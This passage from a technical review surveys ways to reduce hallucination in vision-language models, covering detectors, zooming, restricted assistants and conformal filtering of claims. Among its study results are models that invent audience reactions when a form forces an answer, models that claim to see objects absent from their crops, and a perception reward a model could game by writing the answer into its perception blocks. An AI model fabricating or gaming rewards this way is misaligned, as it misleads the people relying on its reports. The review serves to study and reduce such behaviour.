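These models were small and trained on less data than many contemporary models, with images of only 224 by 224 pixels and captions of about ten words. Geigle and colleagues could not rule out that grounding tasks would help at a larger scale. Newer models train on far more grounding data, and Qwen Team tests Qwen3-VL on referring expressions, detection and counting. But such tests measure whether a model can find what someone has named. Vicuna also learned to do this, and it did not hallucinate less as a result.

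One later result is more encouraging, though much narrower. *WADE* (2026) describes training Qwen3-VL-2B, a small current model, to locate floating waste in images. The share of test images with at least one false detection fell from 68% to under 9%, but the average counting error rose from 2.5 items to 2.9. Training can evidently reduce false detections in a specific task, but this experiment did not test open descriptions of everyday scenes.

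### Rewarding accurate perception

Another option is to reward the model for perceiving correctly. Reinforcement learning normally rewards only the final answer, so it can't distinguish a misread image from a mistake in reasoning. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method, MoCA, that scores perception and reasoning separately.

The VLM writes its answer in alternating blocks, some for what it finds in the image and others for its reasoning. The perception reward works like the caption reward in RAPID: it is 1 if a text-only model, the "blindfolded reasoner", reaches the correct answer from the perception blocks, and 0 if not. For each attempt at a question, MoCA computes

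return = outcome reward + λ × perception reward

where λ sets the weight of perception. As in VISTA's training, an attempt's advantage depends on how it compares with the average, but here it is simply the difference between the two. If the final answer is wrong, MoCA also adjusts the penalty for the perception blocks. It makes the penalty smaller if the blindfolded reasoner succeeded and larger if it failed.

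Suppose λ is 0.5 and four attempts at counting the knives on a table have returns of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.75. The third attempt described the knives correctly but miscounted them. Its advantage is −0.25, and an adjustment of one half shrinks the penalty for its description to −0.125. The fourth attempt got both the description and the count wrong. Its advantage is −0.75, and the same adjustment increases the penalty for its description to −1.125.

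MoCA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 71.4% to 86.6% on V\*, a test of 191 questions about small details in large photos. Without the perception reward, the same training reached 79.7%, so the reward accounts for nearly half the gain. It made little difference on tests that mainly require reasoning.

For 979 of the descriptions, three people also judged whether the description contained enough information to answer the question. The blindfolded reasoner's verdict matched that of the majority of the judges 86% of the time.

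MoCA assumes that a text report can convey the information needed to answer a question, which Gao and colleagues doubt. Wang and colleagues concede that a maze is hard to describe in words, but argue that step-by-step reasoning needs separate facts anyway.

The reward also has the same weaknesses as RAPID's. It doesn't penalize false details that leave the answer unchanged, and a model could earn it by writing the answer into its perception blocks.

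### Cropping and zooming

Many recent single models can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering. This can help because assistants often work from a reduced copy. According to *Know When to Zoom* (2026), newer Claude models shrink large images to at most 2,576 pixels on the long side. That would reduce a 20-pixel-wide car in an 8,000-pixel-wide drone photo to about six pixels. On real photos, dividing the image into up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of Claude and Gemini by 11 to 14.5 percentage points.

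Lost pixels are only part of the problem. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, examined questions that three VLMs answered wrongly at first but correctly after zooming into the right region. In the hardest setting, the models had first received about one-seventeenth of the original pixels. Enlarging the region from this reduced copy, which adds no information, still corrected 47% to 73% of the failures, depending on the model and test. Enlarging a random region corrected 1% to 3%.

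Giving the language model the region's existing visual tokens a second time corrected only 4% to 19%. So for most of these questions, the encoder had received the necessary pixels, but the model could not use the tokens the encoder produced. This fits Gao and colleagues' diagnosis and shows that a second look often solves the problem. However, Ge and colleagues supplied the correct region, which an assistant would have to find itself.

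A model can also zoom in without using what it finds. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three models that zoomed in on more than 94% of questions, but zooming raised their accuracy by at most 3 points. To see how the models interpreted their crops, the researchers replaced the first crop for each V\* question with either one that contained the object the question was about or a random one that did not. They then checked whether the model's next statement was right. The table includes their own model, FaithTwI.

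| Model | Object in the crop, but the model denies it | Object not in the crop, but the model claims to see it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% |

DeepEyes reported the object as present almost regardless of what the crop showed, while CodeV usually reported it as absent even when it was there. CodeV's training had rewarded crops of the right region to prevent decorative zooming. *CodeV* (2025) counts a correct answer as faithful if at least one crop contains the object, without checking what the model concluded from the crop.

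Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training to find out how the problem develops. During training, the model's accuracy on V\* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of false claims about crops rose from 51.7% to 100%. The researchers suspect that many training questions didn't require a zoom, so the model could earn its reward from the full image and ignore the crop.

FaithTwI therefore trains on questions for which a zoom is useful to the model at its current stage:

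accuracy with the image and the correct crop − accuracy with the image alone ≥ δ

If a model answers a question correctly in three of eight attempts without the crop and seven of eight with it, the gain is 0.5, and the question qualifies if the minimum gain δ is 0.5 or less. As the model improves, some questions stop qualifying. Zhao and colleagues also hid the relevant part of some images and trained the model to reply that it could not answer. To keep the model from giving that reply whenever an image looked edited, they made similar edits outside the relevant part of other images and kept the original answers.

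FaithTwI shows what a small single model can now do. It builds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and raised accuracy from 78.5% to 90.1% on V\* and from 67.9% to 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K, another test with very large images. It also scored higher than CodeV on two hallucination tests, HaloQuest (70.7% against 62.2%) and VizWiz (57.1% against 54.9%). However, when its own crops missed the object, it still reported the object as visible 18.2% of the time.

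### When answers ignore the boxes

A user can inspect a crop or a box, but in a single model nothing forces the answer to agree with it. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, measured how often it does. They used pairs of images, an original and an edited version, and asked the same question about both. Separately, they had the model draw a box around every instance of the object in question. Their measure is

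USE = share of pairs with different answers, among pairs where the model's boxes differ

For example, one edit changes the number of legs on a pig. If the model draws a different number of boxes around the legs in the edited picture but gives the usual number of legs both times, its answer has not followed its perception. The question is the same for both pictures, so its wording can't explain a change in the answer. The measure also needs no answer key, because it compares the model only with itself.

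The first two columns of results below are for photos with an object edited out. The last two are for pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as animals with the wrong number of legs. "Boxes first" means the model received its own boxes before it answered.

| Model | Object removed, direct answer | Object removed, boxes first | Contradicts common knowledge, direct answer | Contradicts common knowledge, boxes first |
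|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.2% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 60.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.0% | 99.0% | 24.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.2% | 100% | 19.6% | 65.2% |

In ordinary photos, these models' answers mostly follow their bounding boxes. When a picture contradicts common knowledge, the models usually answer from their language prior instead, and the larger Qwen model does only somewhat better than the smaller one. This is a problem for the third position, because a model can apparently detect an extra leg and still give the usual number of legs.

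Step-by-step reasoning hardly helped with these pictures, and it made Qwen3-VL-8B less accurate on the photos with removed objects. In its reasoning about one photo, the model described a horse that had been removed, citing the presence of a mounted police officer as justification.

When a VLM answers from the boxes it draws, it acts as its own detector. This is a kind of restriction, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses as other restrictions. On higher-resolution versions of the edited pictures that contradict common knowledge, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 8.1% to 29.8% when it answered from its boxes. InternVL's fell from 10.5% to 7.2%, probably because it drew the right number of boxes for only 13% of the pictures.

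The models also drew what Ding and colleagues call ghost boxes, often where a removed object had been. In those cases, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 46.7% of the time when it answered directly, but always wrong when it received its boxes first. Across all questions about removed objects, receiving the boxes first lowered its accuracy from 82.1% to 70.9%.

Boxes are an imperfect record of what a model perceives. With small images, InternVL drew a correct box for only 0.5% of the V\* questions but answered 52.9% correctly, compared with 35.1% without an image. Its direct answers must have used visual information that its boxes missed. An assistant restricted to those boxes would lose that information, though it would also avoid some of the errors that come from the language prior.

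## What a structural restriction guarantees, and what it does not

An assistant that answers only from bounding boxes will repeat the detector's errors. If the detector draws a box where a bowl used to stand, "There is a bowl on the table" satisfies the restriction but is false. Calling such an answer "grounded" can suggest more than the architecture provides, so the guarantee should be stated exactly.

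### The guarantee

Let R be the set of perception records for a scene, and C(A) the set of claims in an answer A. A restricted assistant guarantees that

for every claim c in C(A): R ⊢ c

where R ⊢ c means that c follows from the records by a fixed list of rules. One rule might turn the record "cup, 0.78" into "There is a cup." Others might count records, or compare two positions to get "to the left of".

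This formula doesn't refer to the kitchen itself. For c to be true, the records it is based on must be true, and the rules must never lead from true records to a false claim. A program that receives only the records can't check whether they are true.

Errors in a restricted answer can be traced to their source, which is usually not possible with a free-form answer. If a restricted answer contains a false claim, at least one record or rule behind that claim must be wrong, and the log lists the ones to inspect. A developer investigating a false "bowl" can look up the region, score and time, and find the round lid that the detector mislabelled.

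These guarantees hold only if code enforces the restriction, since a language model may ignore a prompt that tells it to stay within the records. Code can also enforce a learned component's decision. *HKVLM* (2026) describes a "perceptual veto", under which a system names an object only if the matching region passes a trained check and the match score exceeds a threshold. The code blocks any name that fails either test, but the trained check can still mistake a lid for a bowl.

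### From sentence to claim

The guarantee also depends on a program correctly identifying the claims a sentence makes. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) collects captions that mention an object without asserting that it is there, for example in a negation, a statement of purpose or a description of a sign that reads "no dogs". "There is room on the table for a bowl" doesn't claim that a bowl is there, but a program that requires a record for every noun would wrongly delete the sentence. Missing a claim is more dangerous than deleting a harmless sentence. "Dinner is ready" contains no noun for a plate or a pan, but a blind user would take it to mean that there is food in the kitchen.

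One way to avoid the problem is to write the claim before the sentence that expresses it. *MM-CondChain* (2026) does this to produce test questions about images. A multimodal model records visible facts about an object, such as the colour and position of a car. The system then writes a claim as a small program, such as `color == "red" and position == "left"`, and runs it against the record. A language model puts the claim into words only if the program gives the intended result. Another model checks that the wording matches the code, so this last step can still go wrong.

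With this method, "verified" means only that a statement is true of the record. In the invented kitchen photo, a knife is on the table, but its score of 0.41 is below the threshold of 0.5, so the program `count("knife") == 0` returns true.

### False detections

The simplest error that a structural restriction does not prevent is a wrong record. If the detector labels the lid "bowl" with a score of 0.62, the assistant tells the user about a bowl even though every later step works as designed.

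Errors of this kind add up over an answer. Suppose an answer about the kitchen makes five claims, each from its own record, and each record is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five claims are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so nearly one such answer in four contains a mistake. Independence is a strong assumption, because a dark or blurred photo can spoil several records at once. If the errors always came together, the whole answer would be right 95% of the time. If they never did, it would be right 75% of the time. The figure of 77% is therefore close to the worst case, but a developer who knows only the reliability of single records can't rule the worst case out.

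### How often detectors find what is not there

Given the name of an absent object, an open-vocabulary detector should return nothing, but older systems are often bad at this.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *VIRO*, tested Grounding DINO on descriptions that matched nothing in the image. It correctly returned nothing for 22.8% of them in a set about people and 16.0% in a set about other objects, and reported false matches for the other 77% and 84%. The descriptions were phrases like "a middle guy in red", and a photo may well contain a near match, such as a guy in blue. The rate of false matches for single names such as "knife" could be much lower.

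Rather than rely on a higher detection threshold, Park and colleagues add a check with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. Their system cuts out each region the detector returns and compares the proposed label with a list of K common categories, one at a time:

S = average over k of: exp(m(label) / τ) / [exp(m(label) / τ) + exp(m(category k) / τ)]

Here m is CLIP's match score for the region and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the formula separates close scores. For the lid, the system would compare "bowl" with each category on the list and discard the region if "bowl" did not outscore them by enough on average.

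The full system rejected 50.2% of the unmatched descriptions of people. Much of the gain came from breaking each description into steps and stopping if any step found nothing, which raised the rate from 22.8% to 38.9% before any CLIP check. Replacing the single fixed CLIP threshold with a separate one for each label raised the rate from 43.1% to 50.2%, but it also reduced the share of real targets the system located, from 74.4% to 71.9%.

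Results from other tests vary more. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) reports that on RoboRefIt, one of its two datasets, Grounding DINO and another detector did better when the target was absent than when it was present. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO produced many false detections with fairly high scores, YOLO-World often missed objects, and OWLv2 fell in between. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) notes that Grounding DINO's scores vary with an object's size, its prominence and how much of it is in view, which makes it hard to find one threshold that works for all images. A published error rate is therefore of little use to a developer whose detector, threshold or photos differ from those tested.

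### What recent detectors do about it

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, described a detector from Meta that treats "Is there a knife?" and "Where is it?" as separate questions. A component called the presence token estimates from the whole image whether the named thing is there at all. The final score for a region is

score = P(object is in the image) × P(region matches, given that the object is in the image)

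If a shiny strip on the table scores 0.9 for looking like a knife but the presence score is only 0.3, the product is 0.27, which is below 0.5, so the system discards the region.

Carion and colleagues also trained SAM 3 on hard negatives, which are phrases for absent things that an earlier version was likely to detect by mistake. They measured yes/no decisions about whether a thing was present with a correlation coefficient on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People scored 0.94. Adding 30 hard negatives per image raised the model's score from 0.44 to 0.68. In a separate experiment, the presence token raised the score from 0.77 to 0.82, while the accuracy of the regions fell slightly.

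*SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) compared such decisions across several systems. The "present" column below covers seven unusual kinds of target, including shadows, mirrors, camouflaged animals and edges.

| System | Returns something when the target is present | Returns nothing when the target is absent |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 35.9% | 99.6% |
| SAM 3 with the presence score fixed at 1 | 90.5% | 22.4% |
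| Grounded SAM 2, which builds on Grounding DINO | 82.8% | 38.4% |
| UNVEIL, Wu and colleagues' own system | 98.8% | 84.7% |

SAM 3's 99.6% is an average over three sets of images. Two of them are weak evidence of reliability because they use phrases such as "camouflaged object", which SAM 3 rejects almost every time even when the object is there. The third uses ordinary names, and its rate must also be nearly 99% for the average to be this high. SAM 3 is also good at finding ordinary things, with a median acceptance rate of 99% in Wu and colleagues' tests. So a current detector can be far more reliable than Grounding DINO for ordinary names. However, Wu and colleagues also cite a study, CAFE, in which SAM 3 and other models often failed to reject misleading prompts about edited images.

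The presence score can also cause the opposite kind of error. On a set of photos of transparent objects, SAM 3 accepted "glass" for 93% of the images and "see-through object" for 1%. Another part of the model had located the objects about equally well for both phrases, but the presence score suppressed the results for "see-through object". If a user asks about "see-through things" in the kitchen and the system passes that phrase to SAM 3, the record will almost certainly be empty, even if there are glasses on the table.

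### Claims that no record can support

An object outside the detector's vocabulary produces either no record or a wrong one. COCO's 80 labels don't include "corkscrew", so a detector limited to them will miss a corkscrew or label it as something else. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) shows several detectors returning fairly high-scoring false detections on background objects. Grounding DINO did this when the prompt did not include the object's real name. An open-vocabulary detector can label the corkscrew correctly, but the system still has to query it for "corkscrew", and a user who asks "What's that thing by the cup?" hasn't supplied a name to search for.

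Relations and verbs are a separate gap in the guarantee. SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases, such as "striped cat", so "person holding a knife" isn't a valid query. Neural Baby Talk let its language model write such words without a record. A strict system has to derive them from records by rules, as VIRO does when it compares boxes to decide whether one thing is to the left of another.

Only some of these rules are sound. If the cup's box lies to the left of the oven's box, the cup is to the left of the oven in the photo. But if the cup's box lies inside the table's box, the cup may be on the table, or the person may be holding it in front. A rule that infers "on" from the overlap can therefore produce a false claim from two true records. To say "drinking", the assistant needs a record from a program that recognises actions, and that program will make its own mistakes.

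### Old frames and the wrong cup

A sensor record may be out of date by the time the assistant answers. Suppose the camera records a knife on the table at 14:02 and a user asks about it at 14:05. "There is a knife on the table" follows from the record only if we assume that nobody has moved the knife since. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) specifies a thing and a period of time in each claim of existence, and an assistant could do the same by answering "There was a knife on the table at 14:02." Code can enforce this, for example by blocking the present tense for records more than ten seconds old.

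Missing frames are harder to handle. If a system examines one frame per second and someone snatches a piece of cake from the table in 0.4 seconds, there is a 60% chance that no frame shows it. Even if the records before and after are correct, they can't support the claim "Nobody has been near the table."

In video and cluttered scenes, it can also be unclear which object a record describes. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) reports on simulated scenes in which other food items gradually hid a named one, such as a can of soup, from a robot's camera. The target was visible in every scene with three items in the way and in 12% of scenes with twelve, but Grounding DINO's average score stayed at about 0.40. When the target was hidden, the detector's score still exceeded its threshold 91% of the time, with boxes around similar items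 nearby. The scores of OWLv2 and SAM 3 fell as the view got worse, but none of their confident detections landed on the target in the most crowded scenes either.

In real video, He found a detection box in 99% of the 138 frames where the tracked object had mostly disappeared from view, and 94% of those boxes missed the object. Confusion with a similar object doesn't fully explain the misses, because most of the frames came from clips with a single object, and the boxes usually missed it in those clips too.

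A restricted assistant can give a wrong answer even when its detection record is correct. If someone asks "Is my cup still on the table?" and only a colleague's cup is there, the record "cup, 0.78" is correct, but the answer "yes" is wrong. To tell whose cup it is, the assistant would need a record of identity, which a category detector doesn't provide.

### True answers that mislead

A restricted answer can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose a parent asks, "What's on the table?" before letting a toddler into the kitchen, and the assistant replies, "There is a cup on the table." The record supports this answer, and it is true, but it omits a knife on the table because the knife's detection score fell below the threshold.

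*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* sensibly counts an omission as an error only if the answer claims to be complete. "The only thing on the table is a cup" makes that claim, but "There is a cup" does not. However, someone who asks what is on a table will normally take either reply as a full list, and the parent has no reason to suspect that the assistant left out objects that scored below 0.5.

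Completeness therefore needs separate evidence. When Carion and colleagues prepared SAM 3's training data, they checked separately whether each marked region was correct and whether the marked regions included every instance of the named thing. A restricted assistant without this second kind of check could at least say, "I can make out a cup, but there may be other things on the table."

### "There is no knife"

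Statements that something is absent are the hardest case, because an absent object leaves no record. Database designers sometimes use a closed-world assumption, under which anything not in the database counts as false. This works for airline bookings, because the airline creates every entry, but it is risky for a detector, which misses some objects.

*Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) describes a system that uses a mild version of this assumption. A VLM receives the image along with the output of Grounding DINO and OWLv2, and its prompt includes the rule "No Detection = Likely No". The VLM may override this rule if the object is clearly visible, but a restricted assistant can't do the same because it doesn't receive the image.

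How likely the inference is to fail depends on more than the detector. Suppose a knife is present in 30% of kitchen photos, the detector finds 70% of the knives, and it raises a false alarm in 2% of the photos without one. Out of 1,000 photos, 300 contain a knife, and the detector misses 90 of them. Of the 700 without a knife, it correctly returns nothing for 686. So the chance that there is a knife when the detector has found none is

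90 / (90 + 686) ≈ 0.12

and "There is no knife" is wrong about 12% of the time. In photos of people chopping vegetables, where perhaps 80% contain a knife, the same detector would make the statement wrong 55% of the time.

How common an object is also affects how often positive claims are wrong. In the original example, "There is a knife" is wrong in 14 of 224 cases, or about 6%. For a corkscrew that appears in only 1% of photos, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about three out of four detections would be false. A developer who has tested a detector only on photos that contain the object knows neither of these error rates.

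*DASH* (2025) describes a pipeline that searches for images in which VLMs hallucinate a particular object. To exclude images that contain the object, the pipeline keeps only those that the OWLv2 detector scores at 0.1 or below. When people inspected a sample of the remaining images, 5.2% contained the object and another 7.8% were unclear, for instance because nobody could tell which chicken dish was shown. These figures aren't a general error rate, because the pipeline selected the images for their ability to mislead a VLM, but they show that even a very cautious threshold misses some objects.

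A restricted assistant can avoid the problem by making a weaker claim, such as "I did not detect a knife." This is true if the system searched for "knife" and no region passed the threshold, and a log entry can prove it. The answer is less helpful than a plain "no", but the assistant avoids telling the parent that the table is safe.

### When a form demands an answer

A structural restriction can cause errors as well as fail to prevent them. Many systems have a language model fill in a form, with fields such as "colour" and "number", because a program can read a form more easily than a paragraph. If the form has no option for "unknown", the model has to enter a value even when the sensors didn't detect one.

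Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this with text instead of images. One set of inputs consisted of 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies (12,400 and 870 in one example) but without the text of any reply. The question was how people had reacted. Since no reply was available, any description of what people thought had to be an invention. Thirteen models received the same inputs and the same question in three conditions:

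- Free text, where a model could simply write that it had no evidence.
- A form in which every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value.
- A form with required fields for the general sentiment, the main themes and a representative reaction, and no way to leave them blank.

The table shows how often the models invented content.

| Model | Free text | Form with an empty option | Form with required fields |
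|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (never filled in the form) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (mostly refused the form) |

Ten of the thirteen models invented an answer every time when the fields were required. This overstates the effect of the form, because most of the open-weight models invented reactions nearly as often in free text. The strongest evidence that structure can cause fabrication comes from GPT-5.5. It made something up in only one of 40 free-text attempts, so it could evidently recognise that the evidence was missing, but it did so in all 40 attempts with required fields.

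Telling the models not to infer sentiment reduced invention in free text from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task. But with required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models that Usman tried, including GPT-5.5. It reduced the rate for phi-4, an open-weight model, from 100% to zero, and Opus rarely invented anything with or without it. Each model had only ten attempts, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop as large as phi-4's.

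A second set of inputs, support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, shows that fields with a fixed list of options are the most dangerous. GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment from the list in all 20 cases. In the customer quote field, which accepted any text, it wrote every time that no quote was available. A model can report missing information in a free-text field even if the designer forgot to allow for it, but can do so in a fixed list only if the list includes that option. General unreliability doesn't explain the result, because GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly when the tickets included a transcript.

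*PhantomFill* has one author and uses artificial inputs without images, but visual systems show something similar. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) describes models that return coordinates for absent objects when a prompt requires them to locate something, which could send a robot's arm to the wrong place. When Park and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B a prompt that allowed it to return an empty list, it rejected 47.3% of the unmatched descriptions of people. Without that option in the prompt, the rate apparently fell to 3.1%.

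### An empty value for every field

Every field in a perception record, a query or an answer needs a value that means "no evidence". In *PostAlign* (2025), for example, the model learns to output a special "reject" token instead of a location when an object is absent, and the system then assigns an empty box.

The rule is necessary but not sufficient, as the middle column of the table shows. Usman also ran five open-weight models with software that allowed only words that fit the form, including "insufficient evidence". They still invented reactions in every attempt. Across 200 attempts, they never used "insufficient evidence" in the fields that described the reaction, though they used it 12 times in a field about how controversial the post was. Usman concludes that the models avoid the option where using it would mean giving no answer. Another possible explanation is that small models complete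 a form in the most typical way, with every field filled in.

A restricted assistant has an advantage here, because a program can often check whether a record exists without using a language model. If the detector returned no cup, code can set the cup's colour field to "no evidence" so that the model never fills it in. This doesn't work when the sensor is itself a VLM, as in VISTA, because the VLM then has to output the empty value itself.

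One empty value is also not enough, because a field can be empty for different reasons, and each supports a different sentence. For the kitchen, the scheme might look like this:

| What happened | Value in the record | What the assistant may say |
|---|---|---|
| The detector searched for a knife and found none above the threshold | not detected | "I did not detect a knife." |
| Nothing searched for a corkscrew | not searched | "I haven't checked for a corkscrew." |
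| The last frame is three minutes old | out of date | "I have no current view of the kitchen." |
| The detector found a cup, but no sensor measures its contents | not measurable | "There is a cup, but I can't tell whether it is full." |

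## Limits on the error rate, and declining to answer

An assistant can trace every claim to a perception record and still be wrong. Someone deciding whether to rely on it may care more about how often its claims are false than about where they come from. Conformal methods use held-out examples to set a threshold that keeps the expected error rate below a level the developer chooses, such as 10%.

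### Choosing a threshold

*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called ConfLVLM. A VLM first writes a free-form answer, and a language model splits it into claims. A scoring program gives each claim a number that should be higher for true claims. Code drops every claim that doesn't score above the threshold, and a language model merges the rest into a short answer.

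To find the threshold, the developer needs a calibration set, which consists of images, the VLM's answers about them, and a label for each claim saying whether it is true. For each image, ConfLVLM finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. This is simply the highest score that any false claim received. It sorts these numbers from low to high and uses the one at position

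k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where n is the number of calibration images and α is the share of answers that may contain a false claim.

Suppose a developer has nine labelled kitchen photos and accepts an α of 0.2. The VLM made no false claims about the first photo, which counts as 0. The highest-scoring false claims in the other eight scored 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61 and 0.83. So k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth number is 0.61. Now suppose the VLM describes the invented kitchen, with scores of 0.94 for the person, 0.91 for the table, 0.78 for the cup, 0.41 for the knife, 0.35 for the bowl and 0.22 for the chair. The answer keeps the person, the table and the cup, but again leaves out the knife.

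If the new photo is like the other nine, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those ten cases its score is no higher than 0.61, so the code removes it along with any other false claims. This guarantees that at least 80% of such answers will contain nothing false.

The argument doesn't require the scores to be any good. With a poor score, the threshold simply ends up higher and more true claims disappear. It does require exchangeability, meaning that the new photo could swap places with any calibration photo without changing the probabilities. (Verifier-Guided Decoding's threshold has no such guarantee.)

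### What ConfLVLM removed

Li and colleagues tested ConfLVLM on 500 everyday photos from COCO, 500 chest X-rays and 500 scanned invoices. They used 400 images of each kind for calibration and 100 for testing, and repeated this with 50 random splits. For the everyday photos, they scored each claim by how well CLIP matched it to the image. These are the results for an α of 0.1:

| Model | Answers with a false claim, before | Answers with a false claim, after | Removed claims that were true |
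|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% | 10.2% | 66% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.0% | 9.4% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 79.3% | 10.5% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% | 9.7% | 95% |

The paper's abstract describes the drop for LLaVA-1.5 as a fall in the error rate of claims, but its results table shows a fall in the share of answers with at least one error. The last column follows from the paper's detection scores. ConfLVLM removed 95.3% of LLaVA's false claims, but two thirds of the claims it removed were true. The same scores imply that about a third of LLaVA's claims were originally false, and that the filter removed roughly nine in ten of all its claims. ConfLVLM therefore reached its target mostly by deleting nearly all claims, and CLIP contributed only a little.

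In one published example, LLaVA's answer about a photo of a bathroom listed a bathtub full of water, a toilet, a potted plant, a sink and a mirror. Filtering removed all of these and left only the claim that the bathroom's atmosphere appeared clean and well-maintained. Phi's and Llama's answers about the same photo were empty after filtering. A vague claim is hard to get wrong, so filtering can easily keep it while removing the specific claims a user would want.

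Developers can loosen the rule by allowing each answer a limited amount of error. Li and colleagues assigned points to each type of error and capped the total per answer. For MAIRA-2, a model that writes radiology reports, raising the cap from 0 to 3 cut the share of empty answers by more than half. However, a claim that directly contradicts the physician's report counts for 3 points, so an answer can contain one such claim under the higher cap.

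### IntroConformal

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, set a limit on a different quantity. For each answer, they compute the share of the kept claims that the image doesn't support, and they require that

E[unsupported claims kept / all claims kept] ≤ α

where E means the average over new images and an empty answer counts as 0. An answer with one false claim out of ten counts as 0.1 here, whereas ConfLVLM at its strictest setting would count it as a failure.

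The argument about ranks no longer works for this quantity, because removing a true claim makes the share of false ones go up. Atabuzzaman and colleagues therefore try many thresholds on the calibration set and add a safety margin to each result. A threshold passes if

average share on the calibration set + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ α

Here δ is the accepted risk that the calibration images were unusually easy. With 400 images and α and δ both set to 0.1, the margin is about 0.054, so a threshold passes if the average share across those images is at most 4.6%.

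This margin is right for a single threshold, but the procedure tries up to 20,000, and some may pass by luck. To cover them all, the margin has to grow to √(ln(20,000/δ) / 2n), or about 0.124. The level that the method really guarantees is then

0.10 + 0.124 − 0.054 = 0.17

Atabuzzaman and colleagues report this correction. At the setting they call 10%, they guarantee with 90% confidence that the expected share of unsupported claims is at most 17%. They could not have guaranteed 10% with this design even if the calibration set contained no errors, because the margin alone exceeds 10%. With a shorter list of 17 thresholds, fixed in advance, the margin would be 8%, and an average share of 2% in calibration would be low enough to guarantee 10%. In their tests, the average share never exceeded 7.5%.

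IntroConformal's main improvement is a better score. It gives each claim back to the VLM that made it, together with the image and the question "is the following statement true?", and computes

score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

LLaVA-1.5 gave even its false claims an average score of 0.66, compared with 0.86 for true ones. Calibration compensates for this bias towards "yes" by setting the threshold at 0.94. On COCO photos, the score's AUROC was 0.819 for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 0.631 for CLIP. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the corresponding figures were 0.699 and 0.516.

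The better score left fewer answers empty in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The table shows five of them.

| Images and model | Empty answers, ConfLVLM | Empty answers, IntroConformal |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, LLaVA-1.5 | 57% | 25% |
| COCO, Llama-3.2 | 51% | 13% |
| COCO, Qwen3-VL-8B | 30% | 0% |
| Birds, cars and dogs, LLaVA-1.5 | 61% | 78% |
| Invoices, LLaVA-1.5 | 77% | 40% |

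Some of this gain could come from an easier target, since the two methods limit different quantities. But for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, 91% of answers with IntroConformal and 90% with ConfLVLM had no false claims, so most of the gain there seems real.

The filter still removes many true claims. For one photo of a pizza, it correctly removed claims about some cups (score 0.70) and a person (0.39) that weren't there, but it also removed a true claim about a wine glass because its score of 0.927 was just below the 0.94 cutoff. For Qwen3-VL, the filter left no answer empty, but 88% of the claims it removed were true.

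The guarantee also depends on the labels, since they define what counts as an error. GPT-4o labelled the COCO photos, and GPT-5.4 labelled the others, agreeing with one human checker on 86% of 372 claims. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of the COCO labels at random, the filter became more cautious, and the share of empty answers for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 25% to 77%. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because if the labelling model makes the same errors as the VLM, such as accepting a plausible chair that isn't in the photo, calibration will count those claims as true and set the threshold too low.

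### Looking again before dropping a claim

A person who isn't sure whether there is a knife on the table will usually look more closely before giving up. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, built a conformal method that does something similar. It first compares how probable the VLM finds a claim with the photo and with a black image:

score = ℓ(photo) − ℓ(black image)

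Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the claim's words, so a score near zero again means the image made little difference. For borderline scores, the method also runs the VLM on five enlarged crops and uses the highest result in place of ℓ(photo). In one example, a claim about a kite scored 0.08 with the whole photo but 1.30 with a crop around the kite.

For the guarantee to hold, the threshold must be calibrated on scores that already include the crops. A threshold calibrated on the original scores is too low for the new ones, because taking the highest of several results can only raise a score. This affects invented objects too, since one of the crops may contain something that looks a bit like a bowl. Xu and colleagues applied the original threshold to the new scores on 3,000 claims with a limit of 10%, and the error rate exceeded the limit in all 300 random splits. In the kite example,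 recalibrating raised the threshold from 0.16 to 0.49.

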